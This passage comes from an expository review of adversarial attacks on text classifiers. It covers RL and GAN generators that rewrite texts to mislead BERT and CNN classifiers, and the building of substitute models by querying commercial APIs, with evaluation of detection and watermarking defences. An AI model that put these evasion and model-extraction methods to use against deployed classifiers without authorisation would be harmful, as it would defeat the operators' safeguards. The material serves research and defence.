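$P_l$ is the probability that the target assigns to the correct label. $R_S$ measures similarity in meaning and $R_L$ similarity in spelling, each with its own trained network. If both similarity scores run from 0 to 1, an exact copy of a text that the target is certain about earns 0.75, while unrelated text that misleads it completely earns 1. The reward can therefore still be hacked, and the pretraining probably did much to prevent this. When Vijayaraghavan and Roy based the reward almost entirely on misleading the target, the output drifted only gradually, which they too credited to the pretraining. For example, a news report about disappointed workers and their "stricken parent firm" became one about "stricken parents and children".

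They tested the method on two convolutional networks, which classify a text by detecting short telltale sequences. One takes words as input and sorts film reviews from the website IMDB into positive and negative. The other takes characters and sorts news stories into four subjects. The paper mostly reports relative falls in accuracy, from which most of the figures below are calculated.

| Texts given to the target | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on news |
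|---|---|---|
| Originals | 89.95% | 89.11% |
| Random edits to one word | 87.7% | 80.5% |
| Translated into German and back | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Rewritten by the generator, pretraining only | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Altered by DeepWordBug | 28.13% | 30.5% |
| Full method without the substitute's signal | 25.7% | 30.4% |
| Full method | 18.5% | 24.8% |

Reinforcement learning made the largest difference within Vijayaraghavan and Roy's method, lowering the target's accuracy on film reviews from 55.7% to 18.5%. The substitute's signal accounts for about seven percentage points of that drop. Without that signal, the method only matched DeepWordBug on news. DeepWordBug, a 2018 attack, trains no generator and misspells the words that matter most to the target. Vijayaraghavan and Roy report no mode collapse, but they changed the pretraining, the baseline and the reward at once, so it is not clear which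 change prevented it.

They then showed crowd workers 100 rewritten texts that had misled the target. Three workers labelled the sentiment of each text, and 94.6% of their labels (about 284 out of 300) matched the original. This is much better evidence than Wong's, which included no human check. However, the workers also saw the original text, which may have influenced their answers, and the sentiment labels provide no evidence about the news stories. The average similarity was 1.916 on a scale from 0 (very different) to 3 (very similar).

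That middling score fits the paper's examples, where the meaning often shifts even if the label might still be correct. In one positive review, a screenplay that "was OK" becomes "mediocre". Another review calls a film "charming, delightful, sad, funny", and the rewrite inserts "disappointing" into the list. The target's prediction changed from positive to negative in both cases, but the new words also make the reviews more negative. In a cleaner example, the rewrite of a negative review misspells "boring" and turns "a complete waste" of talent into "a complete taste". The target classified it as positive, although it still reads as a complaint. The paper concludes that the rewrites preserve meaning, but the human check supports only the weaker claim that they usually preserve sentiment.

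### Bringing back the discriminator, with full access

An attacker with full access to the target classifier can train a generator using the classifier's gradients and doesn't need REINFORCE. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, and also included real discriminators. After training, their generator doesn't need an original text. If the attacker chooses the negative class, for example, the generator writes a new film review that a reader should find negative but the target should classify as positive.

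The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a review into a bell-shaped distribution instead of a single point, and training draws a random vector $z$ from that distribution. The decoder receives $z$ and a vector for the chosen class, and is trained to reproduce the review. Another loss term keeps the distributions close to one standard bell curve, so the attacker can later draw a fresh $z$ from that curve and decode it into a new review. Such decoders tend to ignore $z$ and continue from the previous words. To avoid this, Ren and colleagues introduced the bell-curve term gradually and hid some of the input words from the decoder.

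They first trained the autoencoder by itself. They then continued with a combined loss that has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}+\phi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\sum_k\mathcal{L}^{k}_{\text{disc}}$$

The first part rewards faithful reconstruction. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, is low when the target gives a high probability to the wrong class, and $\phi$ sets its weight. Training on this part requires a gradient from the target back to the generator, so Ren and colleagues replaced the choice of each word with a smooth approximation, as Song and colleagues did in their search for triggers. The third part is the GAN game between the generator and one discriminator for each class $k$. For example, the discriminator for negative reviews compares real negative reviews with those the generator wrote as negative.

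Using one discriminator per class helps keep the labels correct, because a single discriminator would accept any realistic review, including a positive one generated under the label "negative". If training made the generated negative reviews match real ones perfectly, however, the target would classify them about as well as it classifies real ones. The attack therefore needs texts that are close enough to real reviews to convince a reader but different enough to mislead the target.

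Ren and colleagues tested the method on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and longer ones from IMDB, again with a convolutional network as the target. The plain autoencoder, trained without the target or the discriminators, misled the target with 10.3% of its texts on Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% on IMDB. The next table compares versions of the full method with and without discriminators. A text counts as valid if a human reader puts it in the chosen class and the target does not. The paper reports human judgements of 100 texts for each setting.

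| Version | Collection | Misled the target | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without discriminators | Rotten Tomatoes | 94.1% | 15% |
| With discriminators | Rotten Tomatoes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Without discriminators | IMDB | 94.3% | 12% |
| With discriminators | IMDB | 93.9% | 73% |

By the second measure, most of the successes without discriminators were false, although the discriminators seem slightly harmful by the first measure alone. The easiest way to write a "positive" review that the target calls negative is to include words like "bad", but such a review usually is negative, so the target is right. This is reward hacking again, although the generator now learns from gradients instead of rewards. If the hand-checked texts were a fair sample of everything the generator wrote, about one in six successes on Rotten Tomatoes was real without discriminators, and about five in six were real with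 them.

The generator did not show complete mode collapse either. Among a million generated texts, more than 70% differed from every other text in over a fifth of their four-word sequences. The rest, fewer than 30%, were near-duplicates of other texts.

The generator can also rewrite existing reviews. These rewrites misled the target 87.1% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8% on IMDB, slightly more often than TextBugger (85.1% and 90.5%), an attack that misspells or replaces important words. The examples are less fluent than Ren and colleagues suggest. One rewritten IMDB review replaces "read the novel" with "love the book" and is hard to follow in several places. It still ends with "i think it sucks", but the target rated it positive with 94% confidence.

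Training the generator took about one hour on Rotten Tomatoes and three on IMDB. It then produced each adversarial text in 0.014 seconds without querying the classifier. Xu and colleagues call this setting grey-box. It suits a classifier's owner, who has full access and wants many test cases, better than an outsider.

### Limiting what the generator can change

Attackers without full access had to make reinforcement learning more stable. In *ReinforceBug*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021) cited the instability of Wong's training and replaced free rewriting with a choice of 14 kinds of edit, such as swapping a word for a synonym, leaving out a letter or writing "8" for "eight". Their model applies each edit to every text in the collection that contains the word, and may change each word only once per round of training. Most of each text stays the same, so the output can't turn into endless repetition.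 They also used proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the model.

The model may not change names, web addresses or email addresses in emails, because a phishing message with a broken link is useless to the sender. It is rewarded only for edits that pass checks on spelling, grammar and similarity in meaning.

One test again used Enron emails, with a neural network of 98.30% accuracy as the target. The attack succeeded on 33.21% of the emails it trained on and 31.80% of new ones, so the edits it had learned also worked on unseen messages. TextFooler, which looks for synonyms separately for each text, succeeded on 22.31% and 20.98%. Sabir and colleagues claim an average lead of 10% over TextFooler, but their tables show 7 to 8 percentage points across four tasks, and practically no difference on new tweets. A success rate of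 about a third is modest, though far higher than that of Wong's generator.

Pretrained language models made free rewriting practical again. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started from T5, a large pretrained language model that had already learned to paraphrase, and trained it further with REINFORCE. Like Wong, they needed only score access. Their reward handles similarity differently:

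$$r(x,x')=\max\big(0,\min(\alpha,\;\eta\,\delta(x,x')\,V(x,x'))\big)$$

$V$ is the fall in the target's probability for the correct label, $\eta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ caps the result. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. A rewrite that fails any constraint therefore gets no reward, whereas in Wong's sum a high enough score from the target could make up for a complete loss of meaning. The rewrite must not contradict the original, must have a similar meaning and must be acceptable English, and a separate trained model checks each constraint. The new model is also penalized when it assigns its rewrites much higher probabilities than the original paraphraser would, which discourages it from drifting away from normal paraphrasing.

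The model still found loopholes in the reward. One of the training texts was a review saying that the film Safe Conduct "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". At various points, the model shortened the review to "safe conduct.", padded it with a string of "and", added phone numbers, switched to French for a few words, or put "nonetheless" at the end. Roth and colleagues had to revise the reward repeatedly, and finally added rules against large changes in length and against opening or closing with a contrast word that the original did not have. Each constraint only approximates what a human reader would accept, so a generator trained against it may find the cases where the two differ.

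The model wrote 48 rewrites of each test text, and the attack counted as successful if at least one misled the target and met the constraints. Training the paraphraser raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on sentences from financial news. These figures come from the paper's tables, but its text gives 61.9% and 82.0% for the trained model. Both sets of figures are for the best of three runs, because results varied a lot with the random starting point.

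One financial sentence says that net sales "decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million". The trained model changed "decreased" to "were limited", and the target's answer went from negative to neutral, although the figures still show a fall. In a small check with human readers, only 59% of the trained model's adversarial texts from the financial test kept their original label, compared with all of the untrained paraphraser's texts. If only 59% of its successes are counted, the trained model's success rate drops from 88.1% to about 52%, still well above the untrained model's 11.3%. But the automatic constraints clearly let through many rewrites with a different meaning.

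Some mode collapse remained. When the model sampled its rewrites at random, they became markedly less varied as training went on. A related attack in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (2024) includes a diversity score in the loss, along with a detector that identifies the language of the output.

### What training adds to a search

In *RL-ATTACK*, the newest of these attacks, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a trained model with a separate search on each text. They used BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, to propose replacements. They trained only a small final part of it, less than 1% of its parameters, with the fall in the target's confidence as the reward. To attack a text, the program removes each word in turn to find the three that most affect the target's output. It then tries up to 40 replacements for each and keeps those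 that most lower the target's confidence in the correct label.

The targets were BERT classifiers for textual entailment. The attack may change only the hypothesis, as in Zhao, Dua and Singh's experiments.

| Test set | Accuracy after attack, untrained BERT | Accuracy after attack, trained BERT | Queries per text, untrained and trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.73% | 2.03% | 18 and 13 |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 3.00% | 0.90% | 14 and 15 |
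| MNLI, other kinds of text | 2.10% | 0.80% | 32 and 16 |

Training helped on all three sets, but the search with an untrained model had already brought accuracy below 6%. Reinforcement learning helped much more in Vijayaraghavan and Roy's experiments, where the generator had to write the whole text without a search. A trained generator therefore matters most when the attacker can't test many versions of each text.

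Chen and colleagues considered adding a reward for similarity in meaning, as Wong had, but gave it zero weight in the final version. Only the limit of three edits protects the meaning, and there is no constraint on grammar. In their example, the attack replaces a full stop with the letter "g", turning "people." into "peopleg", which misleads the classifier without changing the meaning. Other replacements could change whether the premise entails the hypothesis, and we can't tell how often that happened without labels from human readers.

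Their figure of 13 to 16 queries per text also leaves out the queries used in training. Each reward requires the target to score a new text, or two texts with a self-critical baseline. Chen and colleagues consider this a minor concern because they trained against cheap models running offline. An outsider attacking a commercial service would have to pay for each query and stay within its rate limits. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), an attack on misinformation detectors, avoids reinforcement learning partly because it takes so many queries and partly because it depends on frequent, informative rewards.

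An attacker can make up for the effort of training a generator by using it on many texts, provided that the target stays the same. XARELLO, another attack on misinformation detectors, uses reinforcement learning in a preparatory phase to learn which changes work, and needs far fewer queries afterwards. But according to *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), this may not be possible if the operator updates the classifier frequently.

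## How does an attacker build a substitute model?

An attacker who trains a substitute model queries the target classifier only to collect labelled examples, unlike one who trains a generator against the target. The attacker can then test texts on the substitute as often as they like and use its gradients. This lets them try attacks that normally require full access to the target, even if the target returns only labels.

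Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, set out the general procedure and tested it on images:

1. Collect a few inputs of the kind the target classifies, for example ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. Choose a type of model for the substitute that suits the task.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record the label it gives each one.
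4. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
5. Make new inputs by altering the ones already collected, and return to step 3.

After several rounds, the attacker stops querying and makes adversarial examples against the substitute, for instance with the fast gradient sign method.

### New inputs from the substitute's gradients

The fifth step determines how many queries the attacker needs. The attacker cannot label every possible image. Papernot and colleagues tried images of random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn. They suspected that noise was too unlike real inputs. Their alternative, Jacobian-based augmentation, starts from real images and uses the substitute to decide how to alter them.

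The Jacobian of the substitute $F$ is a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the score for that class changes as the pixel gets brighter. For each image $x$, the attacker takes the row for the label $O(x)$ that the target gave it, keeps only the plus and minus signs, and moves every pixel by a small step $\lambda$:

$$S_{\rho+1}=\{x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(J_F(x)[O(x)]) : x\in S_\rho\}\cup S_\rho$$

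$S_\rho$ is the collection of images after $\rho$ rounds. Each round keeps every old image and adds one altered copy of each, which the target then labels. The substitute's output is especially sensitive to these changes, so the new labels help correct its decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. The aim is to match this boundary to the target's with few queries, even if the substitute's accuracy stays low.

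A positive $\lambda$ moves the copy further into its class, as measured by the substitute, and a negative $\lambda$ moves it towards the boundary. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, switched the sign of $\lambda$ every three rounds. The share of test digits on which a neural substitute matched a neural target rose from 78.01% to 89.28%. Their explanation is that repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond the permitted brightness range, where the program has to cut them off.

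The collection doubles in every round, so 100 images become 102,400 after ten rounds, and each one costs a query. Reservoir sampling keeps this growth in check. After the first $\sigma$ rounds, the program copies only $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round. It goes through the collection once and puts the first $\kappa$ images in a reservoir. For each later image, in position $i$ counting from zero, it draws a random whole number from 0 to $i$. If the number is below $\kappa$, the image replaces the one in that place in the reservoir. Every image has the same chance of ending up there. Starting from $n$ images, the total number of queries is

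$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma}+\kappa(\rho-\sigma)=100\cdot 2^3+400\cdot(10-3)=3{,}600$$

With this saving, the neural substitute still matched 82.90% of the neural target's labels. It matched about as many for logistic regression and for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. It matched only 48.62% of a decision tree's labels. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the tree was hard to copy because it has no gradient, but the nearest-neighbour classifier also has no gradient.

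Researchers tested the procedure on models they could not inspect by uploading digit images to three commercial services, which trained classifiers automatically. The first, MetaMind, produced a neural network with 94.97% accuracy. A substitute that started from 150 digits reached only 81.20% accuracy, yet 84.24% of the adversarial images made against it misled the target. When the researchers started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy fell to 67.00%, but 78.72% of the adversarial images still misled the target. With logistic regression substitutes built using 800 queries, the success rates were 96.19% against Amazon's classifier and 88.94% against Google's.

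These results come from small grey images, and the attack could shift each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Amazon's classifier was also a logistic regression, which probably made it easier to copy and mislead. The results are historically important mainly because the attacker needed only the labels the target returned and none of its training data.

An attack that uses a substitute can succeed more often than one with full access to the target. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist adversarial images, using pixel changes of 0.15, and then attacked it with changes of 0.3. They misled it with 10.12% of the images when they used its own gradients and 38.54% when they used a substitute's. This kind of training can flatten a classifier's gradients around the training images without making it robust to larger changes, but it does not flatten the substitute's gradients.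 When the training also used changes of 0.3, neither attack succeeded more than 1.31% of the time.

### The step that fails for text

An attacker can carry out the first four steps with text, but the fifth fails because a small step along a gradient doesn't lead to another sentence. Swapping whole words or characters according to the gradient, as in HotFlip, would at least produce text. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) reports in a footnote that choosing queries this way had limited success.

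Someone attacking a text classifier therefore has to get new texts from somewhere other than the substitute's gradients. They can collect auxiliary texts or invent sequences of words. They can still use the substitute to help choose among the texts they already have.

### Copying a subjectivity classifier

In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) tried the first approach on a public online classifier that labels texts as subjective or objective. They knew nothing about its algorithm or training data. The free licence allowed 1,000 calls a day, so labelling their 6,000 tweets takes at least six days.

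They removed links, punctuation and very common words such as "the" from the tweets. They then represented each tweet by how often it contained each of the 1,000 most frequent remaining words. The substitute was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 30 units. They trained it on 3,000 of the labelled tweets and kept the other 3,000 for testing.

For a target $T$, a substitute $\hat T$ and a set $X$ of test texts, agreement is

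$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat T(x)=T(x)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues report the rest, the disagreement. It was 25.66% on tweets that the target called subjective, 26.04% on those it called objective, and 25.80% overall. That is 774 of the 3,000 test tweets, so agreement was 74.20%.

The overall figure is an average of the two class figures, weighted by class size, so the target must have labeled roughly 60% of the tweets subjective. A substitute that labeled every tweet subjective would therefore have reached about 60% agreement without learning anything, which makes 74.20% a modest result. It would also have disagreed with the target on every objective tweet. To avoid this sort of imbalance, Shi and colleagues chose the network's settings to keep the larger of the two class figures low.

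Agreement differs from accuracy, which compares a model's labels with the correct ones. If the target and the substitute both wrongly label a sarcastic tweet as objective, the shared mistake raises their agreement but lowers the accuracy of each. In this experiment nobody knew the correct labels, so neither model's accuracy on the tweets could be calculated. An attacker can measure agreement without them, and agreement is usually more relevant because the substitute has to imitate the target, including its mistakes. However, an adversarial text has to make the target give a wrong label, and the attacker needs the correct label to confirm that it does.

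### Which texts are worth a query?

When daily calls are limited, the attacker wants to avoid sending texts whose labels the substitute could already predict. In active learning, the model being trained helps choose which examples someone else will label. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues had used this method on the same service a year earlier, in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (2018).

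The researchers started with 200 labelled tweets, using 100 to train a first substitute and 100 to test it. The substitute gives each tweet a score between 0 and 1 and labels it by comparing the score with a threshold, here 0.17. A score close to the threshold means its label is uncertain. They ran new, unlabelled tweets through the substitute, sent only those with scores near the threshold to the target, and retrained the substitute with the new labels. For comparison, they trained other substitutes on the same number of randomly chosen tweets.

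The paper gives percentages for each class, which correspond to 74 subjective and 26 objective test tweets. The table combines them into one count.

| Labelled tweets used for training | Disagreements in 100 tweets, active learning | Disagreements in 100 tweets, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (first substitute) | 33 | 33 |
| 324 | 28 | 31 |
| 679 | 24 | 30 |
| 1,107 | 19 | 31 |

The large gap in the last row is imprecise because the test used only 100 tweets, which gives a count of 19 a margin of error of roughly eight tweets either way. Random choice also showed no improvement between 324 and 1,107 training tweets, although more labels should normally help. In a separate run with 5,000 randomly collected training tweets, disagreement fell to about 13%, so the comparison may make random choice look worse than it is. The selection was also not very strict, since 1,007 of the last 2,000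 candidates counted as close to the threshold.

The 13% is hard to compare with the 25.80% from the later experiment. That substitute had more training tweets, was larger and counted 2,000 words instead of 1,000. Shi and colleagues also chose its settings to minimise disagreement on the test tweets, which makes the result look better than it would on new tweets. An attacker can avoid this by setting aside some labelled texts for choosing the settings, as *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) does in its version of active learning.

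*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) provides broader evidence for active learning. It tested several selection strategies on text classifiers with 10,000 to 30,000 queries. On every dataset, at least one strategy gave higher agreement than random choice, but this does not establish which strategy an attacker should pick beforehand.

### Queries that make no sense

Krishna and colleagues asked whether the attacker needs suitable texts at all. Their targets were versions of BERT that they had trained further for particular tasks. They assumed the attacker would also start from the public version of BERT.

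The attackers made two kinds of query. The first kind was a string of words drawn at random from a Wikipedia-based vocabulary, such as "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the sentiment classifier labelled negative with 76.54% confidence. The second kind was a real sentence or paragraph from Wikipedia, which was grammatical but usually unrelated to the task. For entailment, they made each hypothesis by copying the premise and replacing three of its words at random. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, they built the questions from words in the passage.

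The table gives the results on real test texts.

| Task and target's accuracy | Queries | Kind of query | Substitute's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment, 93.1% | 67,349 | Random words | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| | 67,349 | Wikipedia | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| | 67,349 | Wikipedia, labels only | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Entailment, 85.8% | 392,702 | Random words | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| | 392,702 | Wikipedia | 77.8% | 82.2% |
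| | 392,702 | Wikipedia, labels only | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions, 76.1% | 9,427 | Wikipedia | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| | 9,427 | Wikipedia, labels only | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| | 471,350 | Wikipedia | 72.7% | 84.7% |

The attacker had access to the scores in every row except those marked "labels only". Losing the scores made little difference, so hiding them gives an operator little protection against copying. Random words worked almost as well as Wikipedia text for sentiment and entailment, but training with them failed on the yes-or-no questions. Krishna and colleagues estimated that, at the prices of the time, the sentiment queries would cost $62.35 and the most expensive set just over $500.

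With two classes, these figures also show how many of the target's mistakes the substitute repeats. If $A$ is agreement and $a_T$ and $a_S$ are the accuracies of target and substitute, the share of texts that both get wrong is

$$\frac{1+A-a_T-a_S}{2}=\frac{1+0.949-0.931-0.914}{2}=0.052$$

for the sentiment substitute trained on Wikipedia queries with scores. The target is wrong on 6.9% of the sentences, so the substitute repeats about three quarters of its mistakes. Some of those sentences would probably mislead any model, but if the two models made mistakes independently, they would both be wrong on only 0.6% of the sentences.

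Krishna and colleagues report accuracy, but not agreement, for smaller and larger query budgets. With about 6,700 sentiment queries, a tenth of the number in the table, the substitute trained on random words reached 75.9% and the one trained on Wikipedia text reached 89.6%. Using ten times the number in the table improved neither. Entailment needed more data. A tenth of the queries gave 59.1% for random words and 68.0% for Wikipedia text, and ten times as many gave 77.6% and 79.3%, respectively.

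Nonsense queries work largely because the substitute starts with a pretrained model, so it doesn't have to learn what words mean from the queries. Krishna and colleagues tested this on question answering, where the model picks words from a passage as its answer. Replacing real questions and passages with Wikipedia-based queries lowered a BERT substitute's score by only 4.5 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answers, compared with about 20 points for a network without pretraining. The attacker also doesn't need to know which pretrained model the target uses. On entailment, a substitute based on the larger version of BERT was more accurate than one based on the smaller version, even when the target used the smaller one.

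The high agreement holds for ordinary texts. On new nonsense queries, the overlap between the question-answering substitutes' answers and the target's was only 59.2 points for substitutes trained on Wikipedia-based queries and 50.5 for those trained on random words. Even five targets that differed only in their random starting points often gave different answers to nonsense. Adversarial texts also tend to be unusual, so a substitute that matches the target on 95% of normal reviews may match it much less often on adversarial ones.

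### Two defences and their limits

Krishna and colleagues tested a defence that tries to recognise nonsense queries and answers them at random, so that the attacker learns nothing from them. They trained a detector to separate real entailment pairs from fake ones based on Wikipedia. It was right 99.3% of the time on new examples of the same sort, 99.1% when the fake pairs consisted of random words, and 87.4% when they were real pairs with the words shuffled. But an attacker gets past the detector by sending real texts, which are easy to collect for tasks such as sentiment analysis. An operator also can't treat every unusual text as an attack, because legitimate users send some.

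In the other defence, watermarking, the operator deliberately gives wrong answers to a tiny share of queries (0.1% in this case) and records them. A substitute may memorise these answers, and the operator can later check for them. After ten passes through the data, a watermarked substitute for the entailment classifier gave the planted wrong label on 87.2% of the recorded queries, compared with 2.8% for a substitute trained without a watermark for three passes. The watermarked substitute's accuracy on real texts was only one percentage point lower.

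Watermarking can help prove that somebody has copied a model and put the copy online. It does little against an attacker who wants adversarial texts, because the attacker has no reason to publish the substitute, so the operator never gets to query it.

### Copying with a few hundred queries

Tens of thousands of queries are a lot for an attacker with a daily limit. *MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) used 120 to 960 queries and label-only access, again with BERT models as targets. It found that queries made of random words did not work well at this scale. This may be consistent with the results of Krishna and colleagues, whose substitutes already did much worse when trained on random words than on Wikipedia text with 6,700 queries.

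Few random Wikipedia sentences belong to the rarer class. For a hate speech classifier, the ratio between the two labels could reach 30 to 1. Dai and colleagues therefore used an entailment model to keep only sentences that fit a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review." They then grouped the remaining sentences by similarity, with one group for each available query, and sent the target the most central sentence of each group. The attacker needs to know what the target classifies, but does not need any labelled texts.

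The following agreement figures are averages over ten runs. Active learning here means choosing the sentences about which the current substitute is least certain.

| Target | Queries | Random Wikipedia sentences | Active learning | Filtering and grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Film-review sentences | 201 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
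| | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| Whole film reviews | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| News subjects | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

The 45.2% in the first row was the same in all ten runs, probably because the substitute gave every text the same label. On news, where many Wikipedia sentences resemble the target's texts, careful selection improved the result by only three percentage points at the larger budget.

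Active learning beat the random choice in this table every time, but Dai and colleagues also tested a random choice that collected sentences over several rounds, as active learning does. With 536 queries on film-review sentences, this version reached 84.0%, slightly above active learning's 82.8%. When queries are few, finding sentences that suit the task seems to matter more than choosing those the substitute classifies with low confidence.

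Recent studies confirm that text classifiers can be copied. In *HateBench* (2025), substitutes for three hate speech classifiers reached 93.3% to 95.5% agreement with their targets, and a reproduction study, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), again found high agreement. Attackers still use the basic method of training on auxiliary texts labelled by the target, but they now also apply it to targets without a fixed set of labels. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes an attack that combines the vectors for each text and its labels, groups the results, and trains the substitute to predict the group. Agreement as defined above cannot be calculated directly in this case because the substitute and the target use different labels.

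Researchers are also copying large language models, which output whole texts. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) measures a copy's capability separately from its resemblance to the original, much as Krishna and colleagues separated accuracy from agreement. It compares four copying methods with budgets of up to 10,000 queries. As the budget grew, two methods produced less capable copies. The other two maintained or slightly improved capability, but their copies resembled the original much less at 10,000 queries.

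## Can a GAN replace the data or queries an attacker lacks?

To train a substitute model, an attacker needs suitable texts, which can be hard to find, and the target's labels for them, each of which requires a query. Some researchers have tried to reduce one of these needs with a GAN. Its generator produces training data for the substitute rather than adversarial texts, and the attacker then uses the substitute in the ordinary way. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, had already paired a generator with a substitute to get malware past detectors, but their generator produced the adversarial examples itself.

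### Synthetic samples from 100 tweets

Shi and colleagues used a GAN to save queries when they copied the online subjectivity classifier in 2019. Their first substitute required 6,000 calls over several days. For the second, they used only 100 labelled tweets for training and another 500 for testing, which fits within one day's limit.

An ordinary GAN trained on these tweets would produce unlabelled samples, which are no use for training a classifier. Shi and colleagues therefore used a conditional GAN, in which both networks also receive a label $y$:

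$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\log D(x,y)]+\mathbb{E}_{z,y}[\log(1-D(G(z,y),y))]$$

The discriminator now scores how realistic a sample is for its label. A typical objective tweet labeled "subjective" should get a low score, so the generator has to learn what distinguishes the two classes. After training, the attacker gives the generator a label and random numbers, and it produces a sample for that label. Ren and colleagues needed a separate discriminator for each class, but one is enough here because it takes the label as input.

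The samples are lists of word counts, as in the first experiment, not sentences. The generator takes 100 random numbers and a label and outputs one number for each of the 1,000 words. Because it outputs numbers instead of selecting words, the gradient passes through without the workarounds that text usually requires.

An attacker can't turn the generator's output back into a tweet to send to the target. The generator's last layer gives values between −1 and 1, so a synthetic tweet may contain a word 0.4 times or even −0.2 times, and the paper describes no rounding step. Even whole numbers would not give the order of the words. Each synthetic sample therefore keeps the label that went into the generator, and the target might have given it a different one.

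Shi and colleagues retrained the substitute on the 100 real tweets plus varying numbers of synthetic samples. The counts in the last column are calculated from their percentages.

| Synthetic samples added | Disagreement on subjective tweets | Disagreement on objective tweets | Overall disagreement | Tweets out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.59% | 45.64% | 45.00% | 225 |
| 50 | 32.79% | 28.72% | 31.20% | 156 |
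| 100 | 27.21% | 27.69% | 27.40% | 137 |
| 150 | 30.49% | 26.67% | 29.00% | 145 |
| 200 | 28.52% | 28.21% | 28.40% | 142 |
| 300 | 31.48% | 32.31% | 31.80% | 159 |

They concluded that adding 50 or 100 synthetic samples improves the substitute a lot, but adding too many makes it worse because some of the labels are wrong. They noted that the best result, 27.40%, is only 1.6 percentage points worse than the 25.80% from 3,000 real training tweets.

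### How much did the GAN help?

With 500 test tweets, each figure has a sampling error. For the best result, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.274\times(1-0.274)}{500}}\approx 0.020$$

or about two percentage points. If the errors in two rows are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of nearly three points, so a gap of less than about six could easily be chance. The five results with synthetic samples all lie within 4.4 points of each other. The gap between the worst of them and the result without synthetic samples is 13.2 points, far more than sampling error can explain.

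So the experiment supports the claim that some synthetic samples were better than none, but it does not establish that 100 is the best number or that 300 is too many. The comparison may be somewhat more precise than this calculation suggests, because Shi and colleagues seem to have used the same 500 tweets throughout, but checking that would require the results for individual tweets.

Training adds another source of chance, because the same network can turn out better or worse depending on its random starting point. Shi and colleagues give only one result per row. Dai and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times, and their results varied widely at this scale. With 201 random Wikipedia sentences as queries, agreement with a film-review classifier averaged 67.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. The best run reached 80.7%, which is 12.9 points above the average and nearly as much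 as the GAN seemed to gain. Their runs probably varied more than Shi and colleagues' would have, because each run also drew different sentences. Still, Shi and colleagues measure the GAN's whole improvement against a single substitute trained without synthetic samples, which may have been unusually bad.

Two comparisons suggest it was. The class percentages imply that the target labelled 305 of the test tweets subjective and 195 objective. A substitute that always answered "subjective" would therefore disagree with the target on 39% of the tweets, and one that guessed at random would disagree on about 50%. The substitute disagreed on 45%, so it had learned very little. In the active learning experiment a year earlier, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues had also trained a substitute on 100 tweets labelled by the same service, and it disagreed with the target on only 33 of 100 test tweets. With so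 few test tweets, that figure is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. But if 33% is closer to what 100 real tweets can achieve, the GAN reduced disagreement by only a few points, since the five results with synthetic samples average 29.6%.

The later substitute may simply have had too little training. It had 1,000 inputs and three hidden layers of 50 units, or about 55,000 adjustable weights. Shi and colleagues list batches of 25 samples and ten passes "per time slot". If that means ten passes in total, 100 tweets give only 40 updates, and adding 100 synthetic samples doubles that number. Training for longer on the real tweets alone would have separated this effect from the GAN's. Adding slightly altered copies of the real tweets, a simpler way to enlarge a training set, would have been another useful control.

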